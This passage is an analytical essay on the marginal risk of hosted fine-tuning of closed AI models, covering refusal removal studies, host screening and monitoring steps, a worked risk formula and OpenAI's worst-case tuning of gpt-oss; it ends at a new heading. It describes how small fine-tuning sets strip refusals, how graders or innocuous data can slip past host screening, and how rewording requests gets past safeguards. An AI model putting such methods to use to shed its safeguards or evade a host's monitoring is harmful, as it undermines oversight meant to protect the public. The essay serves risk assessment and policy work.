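# Does restricting fine-tuning of closed AI models reduce risk when open-weight models can be tuned freely?

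## Fine-tuning on a developer's servers and on downloaded weights

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished AI model on new examples or rewards, which changes how the model behaves. A company might use it to make a general-purpose model write in the house style or sort customer complaints by category. Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. The customer sends in examples, the developer trains the model on its own machines, and the customer uses the result over the internet. Other developers publish their models for download, and anyone with suitable hardware can fine-tune them privately.

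Suppose a developer decides that its best model is too capable for strangers to fine-tune, and turns down all requests to do so. Someone who wants a model that writes malware on request then downloads an open-weight model, some months less advanced, and trains it until it stops refusing. That person now has a weaker model than the one the developer withheld, but nobody can monitor its use or take it back. Whether the developer's decision reduced risk depends on how much weaker the substitute is, and on what the developer could have seen and stopped if it had accepted the request.

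A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that determine what it outputs for a given input. Training means adjusting those numbers. A closed model's weights stay with the developer, and others can use the model only through the developer's or a partner's servers. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, run and modify. In hosted fine-tuning, a customer orders the fine-tuning of a closed model and the host carries it out, so the tuned weights never leave the host's servers. The host may be the developer or a cloud company, such as Amazon or Microsoft, that runs other firms' models. The frontier is the set of most capable models at a given date. The capability gap is how far the best open-weight model trails the best closed one, currently a matter of months. Marginal risk is the risk that a decision adds to what would exist without it.

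### What the training does

The commonest method is supervised fine-tuning. The customer supplies pairs, each made of an input and the output the model ought to give. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* recommends at least 100 to 500 of them. The training program then adjusts the weights to make those outputs more probable. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make this sum small:

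$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Here $x_i$ is an input, $y_i$ is the output the customer wants for it, and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gives to that output. The sum runs over only the customer's examples. Preference tuning is a similar method. As Google Cloud describes it, the customer supplies two answers to the same input, one marked as better, and the training favours that one.

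Reinforcement fine-tuning does not require example answers. The customer supplies tasks and a grader, a rule that turns any answer into a score. The model produces several attempts at each task, the grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* gives the example of a puzzle in which the model must replace the question marks between the digits 1 to 9 with arithmetic signs so that the result is 100. The grader can be a simple text comparison, a piece of Python code or another language model with scoring instructions. According to Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models*, the method suits reasoning-heavy tasks and tasks that have no set of correct answers to copy.

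Hosts rarely retrain the whole model for one customer. Google and Microsoft instead train an adapter, a comparatively small set of added weights that works with the unchanged base model. The usual technique, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), makes training cheaper and lets the host keep using the equipment that already serves the base model. People who tune open-weight models also use LoRA because it needs far less hardware than retraining every weight.

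### Why refusals wear off

Before releasing a chat model, developers usually train it to refuse certain requests, such as those for bomb-making instructions. This refusal training is one of their safeguards against misuse. Others operate outside the model, such as classifiers that read its inputs and outputs, account monitoring, and bans. Because refusals depend on the model's weights, anything that changes the weights, including fine-tuning, can change what the model refuses. A classifier on the host's server is a separate program, so a customer's fine-tuning does not change it.

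Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) summarises experiments by researchers at Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM on how easily fine-tuning weakens a model's refusals. The researchers tested one closed model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they tuned through OpenAI's public service, and one open-weight model, Meta's Llama-2-Chat. They first tuned both on openly harmful examples, as an attacker might. Ten examples were enough to make both models comply with most harmful requests, and the tuning cost under $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The tuned models complied with requests for bomb instructions and malware, although the researchers had not trained them on either task.

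Next the researchers wrote examples that contained nothing explicitly harmful and that moderation tools did not flag. The examples only pushed the model to be more responsive to its user, but tuning on 10 to 100 of them had a similar effect. Finally the team tuned the models on popular, harmless datasets of the kind people use to improve a model's general abilities. This also weakened refusals, though less than before. A customer with no bad intentions can therefore make a model less safe without knowing it.

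The sum above may partly explain why harmless data does this. It rewards the model for giving the customer's outputs, which in an ordinary dataset are all helpful replies. If the same weights support both answering and refusing, training the model to answer can weaken its tendency to refuse. No term in the sum rewards continued refusal, so the training does not correct this. The researchers similarly thought that their tuning seemed to remove guardrails on behaviour the models already had, more than it taught them new bad behaviour.

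Ten examples were enough to remove refusals from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Microsoft requires at least ten examples for a fine-tuning job, but warns in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that ten are too few to noticeably influence the model's responses. That is sensible advice for teaching a model a useful task, but removing refusals seems to take much less data than building a skill, as one would expect if the model already had the ability to answer.

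Both of the tested models are now very old, so ten examples and twenty cents are not reliable estimates for 2026. Developers may well have made refusals harder to remove since then. The general worry depends less on those figures than on the mechanism, which applies to any model that keeps its refusals in its weights. Stanford HAI concluded that a closed model with a public fine-tuning service is much closer in risk to an open-weight model than the word "closed" suggests. That seems right for refusals, but less clearly right for overall risk, because the host of a closed model still has other safeguards at several stages of the hosted process.

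### Tuning through a host

The details differ between companies, but a hosted job runs roughly like this:

1. The customer opens an account and picks a base model from the host's list. The host decides what goes on the list, so it can restrict tuning here simply by leaving its best model off. It can also limit a model to customers it has approved.
2. The customer uploads a file of examples. Microsoft automatically checks the file type, the text encoding and the size, which must be under 512 MB. Those are checks of form. A host can also screen the content and reject a file of malware recipes, but the examples that slipped past moderation tools in the 2024 experiments show the limits of that.
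3. The host trains the model, which takes anything from minutes to hours. Because the job runs on its machines, the host can halt it. Microsoft pauses every reinforcement job once the bill reaches $5,000, although this is a spending limit and the customer may resume.
4. The host tests the result. When a customer pauses a job at Microsoft, for example, the company completes safety evaluations before it produces a version that the customer can deploy. A host that finds the refusals gone can decline to put the model into service.
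5. The customer uses the tuned model by sending requests to an address on the host's servers. Every prompt and every answer passes through those servers, where the host can filter them, keep records or cut the customer off.

Reinforcement tuning makes the upload harder to screen. The file contains tasks and a grader, and the tasks may look innocent on their own. What the model learns depends on what the grader rewards, so a reviewer has to understand the grader too. This is easy when the grader is a few lines of Python, but harder when it is a second language model with a long scoring prompt. Microsoft also has a private preview of graders that run at a remote address and send back a score, in which case the host might not be able to see the scoring rule. The host could still test the finished model, which is one reason not to rely on screening the data alone.

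### Tuning downloaded weights

To fine-tune an open-weight model, a user downloads the weights, gathers some examples, runs a training program and uses the result on a private machine. Free training software is easy to find. Mistral AI, a French developer, publishes its own, and its *Fine-tuning API (legacy)* presents that code and the company's hosted service as two ways to fine-tune a model. When users tune the weights themselves, nobody has to approve the examples or test the tuned model. If the original model came with a classifier to filter its answers, the user can leave it off.

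Others have some opportunities to prevent misuse of downloaded weights, but most come early. Before release, the developer can test the model, try to make its refusals harder to remove, or decide not to publish it. A website hosting the files can take them down, but this doesn't affect copies people have already made. If a user rents hardware, the rental company has a customer relationship with them and may have some idea of what they are doing. After that, the next party able to stop the misuse is probably outside the AI industry, such as a bank that detects fraud or the police.

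Many legitimate users tune open-weight models on a host's servers for convenience. Microsoft offers this for Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 32B, Ministral 3B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, and Google Cloud's *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models* covers several sizes of Google's Gemma 4. The host can apply the same checks to these jobs as to any other. But a customer it rejects can download the same weights and tune them independently, instead of having to switch to a different model as they would if the model were closed.

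### What the hosts offer now

Like the developer in the opening example, which will not let customers tune its best model, the largest closed developers mostly limit tuning to older or smaller models. OpenAI is withdrawing its fine-tuning service.

OpenAI launched self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, and it says thousands of organisations have used the service to train hundreds of thousands of models. It is now closing the service in stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one, and on 2 July it stopped accepting them from those that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers will be unable to start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires their base models, which it will do on 14 January 2027 for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their mini versions.

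OpenAI gave practical reasons for closing self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, quotes an email telling developers that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than their predecessors. The email also said that prompting had become cheaper and faster than tuning, and that "we're seeing fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". OpenAI gave no safety reason in the quoted passage and no reason at all in its published timetable. One customer, in the forum thread *OpenAI's self-serve fine-tuning availability*, guessed that the company wanted to save money. These sources don't support citing the closure as a case of a developer judging hosted tuning too dangerous, although the closure does remove whatever risk the service carried.

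By spring 2026, OpenAI's fine-tuning service did not cover its newest models. In April, a reply in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026) said that the public documentation listed no GPT-5 model as available for tuning. When OpenAI began winding down the service in May, a user in *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* named only the GPT-4.1 variants as available for supervised tuning and o4-mini, a small reasoning model, for reinforcement tuning.

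Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud and sets its own timetable for tuning them. In a February 2026 post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), Microsoft promised existing customers more time to train those two models. It lists both for supervised tuning, along with GPT-4.1 and its mini and nano versions. It offers reinforcement tuning of o4-mini to customers generally and of GPT-5 by invitation only. This GPT-5 is the August 2025 version, which is not a frontier model and which OpenAI retires from its own service on 11 December 2026.

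Google, by contrast, is adding models that customers can tune. Supervised tuning of Gemini 3.8 Flash became generally available on 20 November 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes*. Google had released Gemini 4 Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon for general use earlier that month, but its notes on those releases list no tuning for any of them. Google Cloud states that reinforcement tuning covers two older models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Google has not always restricted tuning to its lighter models. An earlier Google Cloud guide gave the limits for supervised tuning of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

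AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists only one Anthropic model that can be tuned through Amazon's Bedrock service, a March 2024 version of Claude 3 Haiku. For ordinary use, Bedrock offers far newer Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 (AWS, *Models at a glance*). If open-weight models trail the frontier by months, a closed model more than two and a half years old can give someone intent on misuse very little that they could not get from a download. Amazon also allows tuning of its own text models Nova Micro, Nova Lite, Nova Pro and Nova 2 Lite. It added reinforcement tuning in December 2025, starting with Nova 2 Lite, and claims average accuracy gains of 66% (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock now supports reinforcement fine-tuning delivering 66% accuracy gains on average*, 2025). The Bedrock list of tunable models also includes open-weight Llama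 models from Meta.

Mistral has given up its self-serve fine-tuning service too. Mistral AI's *Text & Vision Fine-tuning* marks the feature as deprecated and no longer actively supported. It used to cover Mistral Large, Mistral Small, the coding model Codestral, the image-reading Pixtral 12B and several smaller models. Mistral AI now promotes Forge instead, which it announced on 17 March 2026 as a way for enterprises to build models on their proprietary knowledge. Mistral AI's *Forge* advertises every stage from initial training to reinforcement learning and lets customers choose where to run the finished model. Customers get access by talking to the company's staff. Ending the old service only partly restricts misusers, because two of the models it covered, Mistral 7B and Mistral Nemo, are open-weight, and anyone can still download and tune them without Mistral's help.

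## How to calculate the marginal risk of hosted fine-tuning

Refusing to host fine-tuning reduces risk only to the extent that whatever a misuser would use instead works worse. Policy researchers call this comparison a marginal risk assessment. They developed it for deciding whether to publish a model's weights, so it needs some adjustment for hosted fine-tuning.

### Where the concept comes from

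In *Considerations for Governing Open Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argued that the critical question for policymakers considering restrictions on open-weight models was how much risk these models add to that of closed models, or of older technology such as search engines. This added risk, whether large or small, is the marginal risk. For instance, several studies had warned that open-weight models could explain how to make bioweapons, but Bommasani and colleagues pointed out that Wikipedia carried the same information. A model that repeats this information gives little extra help to someone who could have looked it up.

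Two months later many of the same researchers turned the question into a procedure. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, asked analysts to take six steps:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
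4. Look for evidence of what open-weight models add.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They checked seven earlier studies of misuse against this list and found six of them incomplete. In their own trial runs, they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software vulnerabilities, partly because attackers already had such tools and defenders could use the new models too. That judgement was about the models of early 2024, which were far weaker at hacking than today's. They judged the marginal risk considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, partly because people were fine-tuning open image models to depict particular individuals.

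Later in 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) applied the concept to open-weight models in a review that an executive order required. NTIA counted a risk as marginal only if that risk was greater with open weights than with closed ones, exceeded the risk from non-AI technology and from less capable AI models, and came from future releases, beyond the risk from weights already in circulation. It included the last condition because restrictions work best on models that are not yet released. It also cautioned that the existence of unsafe systems does not make it wise to release another.

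The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), which 96 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described a high-level consensus that marginal risk was the right way to judge openness. The experts defined it as the added risk compared with "a relevant baseline", which is whatever situation the analyst takes as the starting point. They also warned of a "boiling frog" problem, in which each new model may look acceptable because it adds only a little risk to what already exists, while the total climbs to a level nobody would have agreed to at the outset. They proposed fixing a tolerable level of risk first and holding every release to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) repeated the warning and said that estimating marginal risk is complex and depends on context.

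Researchers still mostly ask about the marginal risk of open releases. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, proposed the most intensive testing for open-weight models that exceed the closed frontier, standard evaluations for those that match it, and lighter measures for those well below it. The size of this marginal risk is also unsettled, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists the risk that open-weight models add to that of closed ones among the field's uncertainties.

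### Turning the comparison round

This literature covers the effect of publishing weights in a world that has closed models. A developer deciding whether to host fine-tuning instead needs to know what changes if it opens a tuning service when capable weights are already public.

Kapoor and colleagues noted that an analyst could choose other baselines, such as the release of a closed model through a host. They also warned against assuming that closed releases are safe, citing the fine-tuning experiments on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Bommasani and colleagues ranked the ways of releasing a model by how much access outsiders get, with hosted fine-tuning between ordinary hosted use and downloadable weights. That ranking is a poor guide to added risk. Hosted fine-tuning gives a customer more access than a chat window does, but if equally capable weights are free to download, the extra access adds almost nothing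 to what a misuser can do.

NTIA's conditions apply here with little change. A risk is not marginal if hosted tuning and open weights create it equally, or if existing downloads have already created it. But reversing the comparison makes two practical differences.

The baseline changes when another company publishes a better open-weight model. Misusers gain a better substitute, so the marginal risk of the hosted service falls even though the service is as dangerous as before. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* notes that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* describes companies that now measure themselves against their competitors. The models available today are the right baseline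 for measuring what one developer achieves by refusing to offer fine-tuning, because those models remain available either way. This comparison doesn't settle whether the developer may relax its restrictions.

Mistakes are also easier to correct with hosted fine-tuning than with published weights, because a host can close its tuning service or withdraw one model from it. The host can then repeat the calculation whenever the baseline changes.

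### When a harm requires a given capability

Suppose that attempts to cause a certain harm always fail with a model below a certain level of capability. The effect of hosted fine-tuning then depends on which models reach that level.

If a tuned open-weight model is capable enough for a given misuse, hosted fine-tuning adds little risk, because the misuser could download and tune that model instead. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) give an idea of which misuses these are. On narrow cyber tasks, the open-weight GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as the closed Claude Opus 4.6, from February. Hosting still adds some risk because it spares customers the trouble of finding hardware and running a training program.

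If only the tuned closed model reaches the level, all the risk that hosting enables is marginal, because none of the successes through the service would have happened without it. A developer that withholds its best model from tuning has this situation in mind.

If neither model is capable enough to help someone cause this harm, hosted fine-tuning adds no risk of it. Tuning may remove every refusal, but a model that can't do the task is not much use to someone who wants to misuse it.

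The same service can be in all of these situations at once for different harms. It might add nothing to the risk of phishing, because any recent model can write a convincing email, but add substantially to the risk of an attack that only frontier models can carry out. A developer therefore has to calculate the marginal risk separately for each harm, as Kapoor and colleagues advised for open releases. The developer also has to repeat the calculation, because open models may be able to enable a harm months after only closed models could.

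A misuser's best substitute for hosted tuning may be the untuned closed model rather than an open-weight one, since a developer that refuses to host tuning usually still sells ordinary access to the same model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that users can sometimes get harmful output from a safeguarded model by rewording a request or splitting it into smaller steps, and that such attacks still succeed fairly often, though less often than before. If a misuser can already get what they need this way, refusing to host tuning doesn't stop them. So even if a closed model is far ahead of open-weight models, that doesn't by itself prove that hosted tuning adds much risk.

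### The formula

Real attempts don't succeed or fail according to a sharp threshold. A better model raises a person's chance of success, an effect that researchers call uplift, so the calculation should use probabilities. It needs four quantities:

- $n$ is the number of misusers who would choose the hosted service if it existed.
- $p_c$ is the average chance that one of them succeeds with the tuned closed model if the host does not intervene.
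- $p_b$ is their average chance with the best alternative, which may be a tuned open-weight model, the untuned closed model or no AI at all.
- $d$ is the share of them whom the host stops before they succeed, for instance by rejecting their training data or closing their account.

If the best alternative is the untuned closed model, $p_b$ should already allow for the filters and bans that apply to ordinary customers.

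Without the service, all $n$ people use the alternative, and on average $np_b$ of them succeed. With the service, the host misses $n(1-d)$ people, of whom $n(1-d)p_c$ succeed. The host stops the remaining $nd$ people, and the result depends on what they do next.

Suppose they give up. The added harm, counted in successful attempts, is then

$$n(1-d)p_c - np_b = n[(1-d)p_c - p_b]$$

This is zero when

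$$d = 1 - \frac{p_b}{p_c}$$

If the host stops a larger share than that, the result is negative, meaning that hosting reduces harm. This happens because hosting draws people away from open-weight models, which nobody monitors, to a monitored service.

Now suppose that the people whom the host stops turn to the alternative instead. They add $ndp_b$ successes, and the added harm is

$$n(1-d)p_c + ndp_b - np_b = n(1-d)(p_c - p_b)$$

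As long as the closed model is a better tool than the open-weight alternative, the marginal risk of hosted fine-tuning cannot be negative. It is zero only if the host stops everyone who tries to misuse the service. Good monitoring reduces the added harm but cannot make the service reduce harm overall, because anyone the host catches has the same options they would have had without it.

The threshold cases are special cases of these formulas. When open-weight models are just as good, $p_b = p_c$, and hosting adds no risk if people switch and prevents some harm if they give up. When only the closed model works, $p_b = 0$, and both formulas reduce to $n(1-d)p_c$. When neither model works, $p_b = p_c = 0$, and both formulas give zero.

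### A worked example

The numbers here are invented to show how the arithmetic works. Suppose 300 misusers would choose the hosted service. Each has a 5% chance of success with the tuned closed model and a 2% chance with the best alternative. The host stops 60% of these misusers.

| | If stopped misusers give up | If they turn to the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Successes without the service | 300 × 2% = 6 | 6 |
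| Successes among the 120 the host misses | 120 × 5% = 6 | 6 |
| Successes among the 180 the host stops | 0 | 180 × 2% = 3.6 |
| Extra successes because of the service | 0 | 3.6 |

The same service, with the same monitoring, adds no successful attempts if people give up, but raises the number by 60%, from 6 to 9.6, if they switch. Without monitoring, it would add nine under either assumption, so the host's safeguards prevent all nine if people give up and 5.4 if they switch.

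The result is zero because 60% is exactly the break-even share for these chances, $1 - 2/5$, so a small error in that share can change whether the service adds or prevents successes. If the people the host stops give up, the service adds 1.5 successes when the host stops 50% and prevents 1.5 when it stops 70%. If they switch to an open model instead, the service adds 4.5 successes at 50% and 2.7 at 70%, so it adds harm at both shares.

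In reality some will give up and some won't. If a share $g$ of the stopped misusers give up, the added harm is

$$n[(1-d)(p_c - p_b) - dgp_b]$$

With half of them giving up, the example comes to 1.8 extra successes.

### Who gives up?

Whether a blocked misuser switches to another tool seems to be the most important unknown in the calculation, and it depends on the kind of misuser. A person acting on impulse may give up after the host closes their first account, and so may someone who fears that the host has given their name to the police. An organised criminal group will probably try another tool, and much of its earlier preparation will still be useful.

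The time a misuser has left also matters. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) modelled misusers as people who are each willing to spend a limited amount of time. If so, the weeks a misuser spends on a hosted attempt leave less time for an open-weight model. Someone whom the host stops late may still try the alternative, but with less than the full chance $p_b$. Stopping someone early, say when they upload their data, leaves them more time to try elsewhere. It is still worth stopping them early, because that prevents whatever they would have done with the tuned model in the meantime.

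A negative result also depends on some misusers underestimating the host, because a misuser who understands the odds will not choose a service that is worse for them than the alternative. In the example, someone who would give up when caught has a 2% chance of success either way, but the hosted route adds the danger of arrest. If the host's monitoring were any better, a well-informed misuser would stay away, $n$ would shrink, and the service's marginal risk would be close to zero rather than negative. Many criminals do make that sort of mistake, but a developer would be unwise to rely on the most capable ones making it.

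### Fuller models and where the inputs come from

The formula is a cut-down relative of more detailed models. Clymer and colleagues estimated how much risk an AI assistant adds each year, given its safeguards, compared with a world in which nobody has deployed it. Their model amounts to

$$U = aD\int_0^\infty [p_{\text{post}}(t) - p_{\text{none}}(t)]\, f_T(t)\, dt$$

Here $a$ is the expected number of attempts, $D$ is the expected damage from each success, and $f_T$ describes how much time misusers invest. The two $p$ terms are the chance of success after time $t$, with the safeguarded assistant and with no assistant. (One of the paper's printed equations has the wrong curve for the no-assistant case, apparently by mistake. The version here follows the definitions in its text.)

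The simple formula replaces those curves with averages, and replaces "no assistant" with the best alternative. In the fuller model, safeguards delay misusers. A person who has to spend days looking for a way past the filters reaches the same chance of success days later, unless they lose patience first. The simple formula instead uses a single number, $d$, to cover both misusers whom the host bans and those who lose patience.

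Both models assume that the service doesn't change the number of attempts, which could easily be wrong. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) estimates the number of attackers and the number of attempts per attacker separately, because AI can attract new attackers and also let each of them attack more often. If hosted tuning attracts $m$ people who would otherwise have tried nothing, it adds another $m(1-d)p_c$ successes. With 20 such people in the example, that adds 0.4 successes.

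Murray and colleagues also estimate the chances of success by showing experts benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty and asking, for each, how likely an attack would be to succeed if that were the hardest task the attacker's model could do. The answers link benchmark scores to chances of success. A developer could run the tuned closed model and the best tuned open-weight model on the same benchmark and use this link to convert their scores into $p_c$ and $p_b$. It could estimate $d$ using a method from Clymer and colleagues, who propose paying a red team to act as misusers and get harmful requests past the safeguards while the developer records how long it takes.

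This method doesn't give precise numbers. Murray and colleagues use ranges instead of single estimates and combine them by running many random simulations. That is sensible here too, because the result of the example switches so easily between positive and negative. A more basic problem, which NTIA pointed out, is that evidence about what a model can do usually arrives after its release, so a developer has to estimate the risk of a new service from the behaviour of older models.

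The figure for $d$ is especially easy to get wrong. It should be the share of would-be successes that the host prevents, which a count of closed accounts doesn't reveal. Suppose that in the example 120 of the 300 misusers are skilled, with a 10% chance of success each, and the other 180 each have a chance of about 1.7%. The average is still 5%. If the host stops the 180 less skilled misusers, it can truthfully report that it stops 60% of misusers, but it prevents only 20% of the successes. The skilled misusers still achieve 12 successes, twice as many as in the table.

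### What the formula leaves out

The formula counts successful attempts as if they were all equally bad. A more capable model may also make each success more damaging, for example by helping a criminal to break into a hospital instead of a corner shop. Clymer and colleagues and Murray and colleagues both multiply by the damage per success. With $D_c$ for the closed model and $D_b$ for the alternative, the formula for misusers who give up becomes

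$$n[(1-d)p_cD_c - p_bD_b]$$

If successes with the closed model do twice the damage, the service in the example doubles the total harm without adding any successes. For harms that could kill large numbers of people, severity may matter most in the calculation.

The formula also leaves out the benefits of legitimate fine-tuning. Most people who tune models are not misusers, and refusing to host their work denies them those benefits. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged the same limitation in their own framework, which has no way to weigh benefits against risks and so cannot by itself settle whether to release a model. A small positive result from the formula is therefore not enough to justify refusing to host fine-tuning, nor is a zero enough to justify agreeing to it.

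Ordinary customers can also weaken a model's refusals by accident, as Stanford HAI reported. They are not among the $n$ misusers, so the formula treats the risk they create as zero. Estimating that risk would require knowing how many tuned models are in use and how often each one fails.

Finally, the formula assumes that each misuser uses only one model. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) showed that people can do more harm with several models together than with any one of them, so a developer that tests only its own model may underestimate the risk.

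## What fine-tuning adds to a model's capacity for harm

The marginal risk of hosted fine-tuning depends partly on how much better a misuser does with a tuned closed model than with the best alternative. Tuning can help a misuser by removing the model's refusals, which gives access to abilities the model already has, and by making the model better at a harmful task. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) calls the first anti-refusal training and the second domain-specific capability training.

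### Removing refusals and adding skill

Fine-tuning a model to stop refusing requests only helps people whose requests it would otherwise refuse. If careful prompting already gets the answer, the user gets much the same answer from the tuned model with less effort. Fine-tuning to improve a model's skills could do more, because the tuned model might complete tasks that the original failed no matter how the user asked.

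A little algebra separates the two effects. Let $q$ be the chance that a misuser gets the untuned model to help, either by asking plainly or by finding a way round its refusals. Let $s_0$ be the misuser's chance of success without the model, $s$ the chance with its full help, and $s'$ the chance with its full help after skill training. The untuned model then gives an overall chance of $qs + (1-q)s_0$. A model with no refusals and the extra skill gives $s'$, so the gain from tuning is

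$$s' - [qs + (1-q)s_0] = (1-q)(s - s_0) + (s' - s)$$

The term $(1-q)(s - s_0)$ is the value of removing refusals. It is zero if the model never refuses or if its help is worthless. The term $s' - s$ is the value of added skill, and it doesn't depend on how often the model refuses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone trying to cause harm has a 2% chance of succeeding alone and a 5% chance with the model's full help. If they can already get past the model's refusals nine times in ten, removing the refusals adds only 0.3 percentage points to their chance of success. If they can get past them only one time in five, it adds 2.4 points. Skill training that raises the chance with full help from 5% to 8% adds 3 points in both cases.

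So the better a closed model's refusals are, the more a host adds to its capacity for harm by letting a customer remove them. Biology may be the clearest case. According to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Strong safeguards of this kind make $q$ small, but tuning does not remove those that are classifiers running outside the model.

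Skill training is more expensive than removing refusals and harder for a host to recognise. Wallace and colleagues point out that training a model for legitimate work in science or cybersecurity can also give it dangerous skills. A host that screens uploads for obviously harmful requests would probably not flag a large set of security exercises, and most customers who upload one will have a legitimate purpose.

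### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the company's gpt-oss-120b model as dangerous as they could before its open-weight release in August 2025. Open-weight developers had usually reported how often the version they were about to publish refused unsafe prompts, which is weak evidence of safety once others can retrain the model. The team assumed an attacker who had technical expertise and millions of dollars' worth of computing time but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They used OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods, so few real attackers would have done better.

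OpenAI's researchers first rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe prompts. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it kept its general abilities. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and separately in cybersecurity. They did not train it to do AI research, the third area of risk that OpenAI tracked, because they judged it to be far from a dangerous level of ability there.

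The study compared its results with those of o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest closed models. For biology, it also compared them with those of three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The biology comparison used a version of o3 without refusals, to represent an attacker who had found a way to bypass them.

| Biology test | Tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Tuned gpt-oss against open-weight models |
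|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge (things experts learn in practice) | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA (finding errors in laboratory instructions) | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1-0528 |
| Gryphon Free Response (long answers about biological threats) | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench (explaining failed experiments) | Worse | Significantly better |
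| Four tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit | Similar on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser |

Removing a model's refusals can raise its score on tests of dangerous knowledge. On the Gryphon test, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the tuned version beat the human experts' score of about 20%. On ProtocolQA, the tuned model stayed below the experts' 54%, even though the team had made extra training data to address that weakness. Wallace and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in biology to the loss of refusals and the use of a browser.

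Neither removing refusals nor training on relevant tasks helped with cybersecurity. The team tested the model on capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles that require breaking into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove. Training on 264 of the easier challenges raised the model's score on professional-level ones slightly, but chance could explain the gain, and the score remained below o3's. In five simulated networks, which required longer attacks, every model including o3 scored 0% without hints. Three other methods of improving the model's performance added at most four percentage points.

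The model failed mainly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Gaps in its hacking knowledge played little part. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively in working through long tasks, so a little extra practice on security puzzles made no great difference. A model whose developer had trained it less thoroughly might gain more from such practice.

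In the formula, tuning for cybersecurity had $q = 1$ and $s'$ close to $s$, so it had hardly any value. The version of o3 available to customers refused only 0.7% of the time on these tests. Someone with an ordinary o3 account would have had a better tool for such puzzles than the tuned gpt-oss, and refusing to host tuning of o3 would not have removed that access. However, the puzzles are exercises, and o3 might have refused a plain request to attack a real company much more often.

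OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did no better than o3. OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a little to the biological capabilities available in open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier, and these results contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

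That conclusion seems reasonable for the models of the time, but the evidence has gaps. Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that they used fairly little training data and simple tools, and that restoring the biology text OpenAI had filtered out might have achieved more. Most of the tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and some of the scores were uncertain by several points. The team also tuned only its own model, so the comparison understates what an attacker could do with DeepSeek R1 or Kimi K2.

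The study compares a tuned open-weight model with o3, a closed model that had its refusals removed but received no skill training. It therefore also doesn't show how much the same training would improve o3, which a developer would want to know when deciding whether to offer hosted fine-tuning. If both models improved by similar amounts, o3 would keep its lead, but the study doesn't establish that they would.

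Researchers have applied parts of this procedure to some other models. Wallace and colleagues gave a closed model, o4-mini, the anti-refusal training but not the skill training. Later in 2025 another team tuned Evo 2, an open-weight model of genetic sequences, on virus genomes that its developers had left out of its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) reports that this tuning improved some of Evo 2's potentially dangerous abilities.

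None of this gives reliable figures for how much fine-tuning adds to the general-purpose models of late 2026. In cybersecurity, for example, the open-weight GLM-5.2 is far more capable before any fine-tuning than gpt-oss was. Models that handle long tasks better might also gain more from specialised training.

### Can tuning restore knowledge that a developer filtered out?

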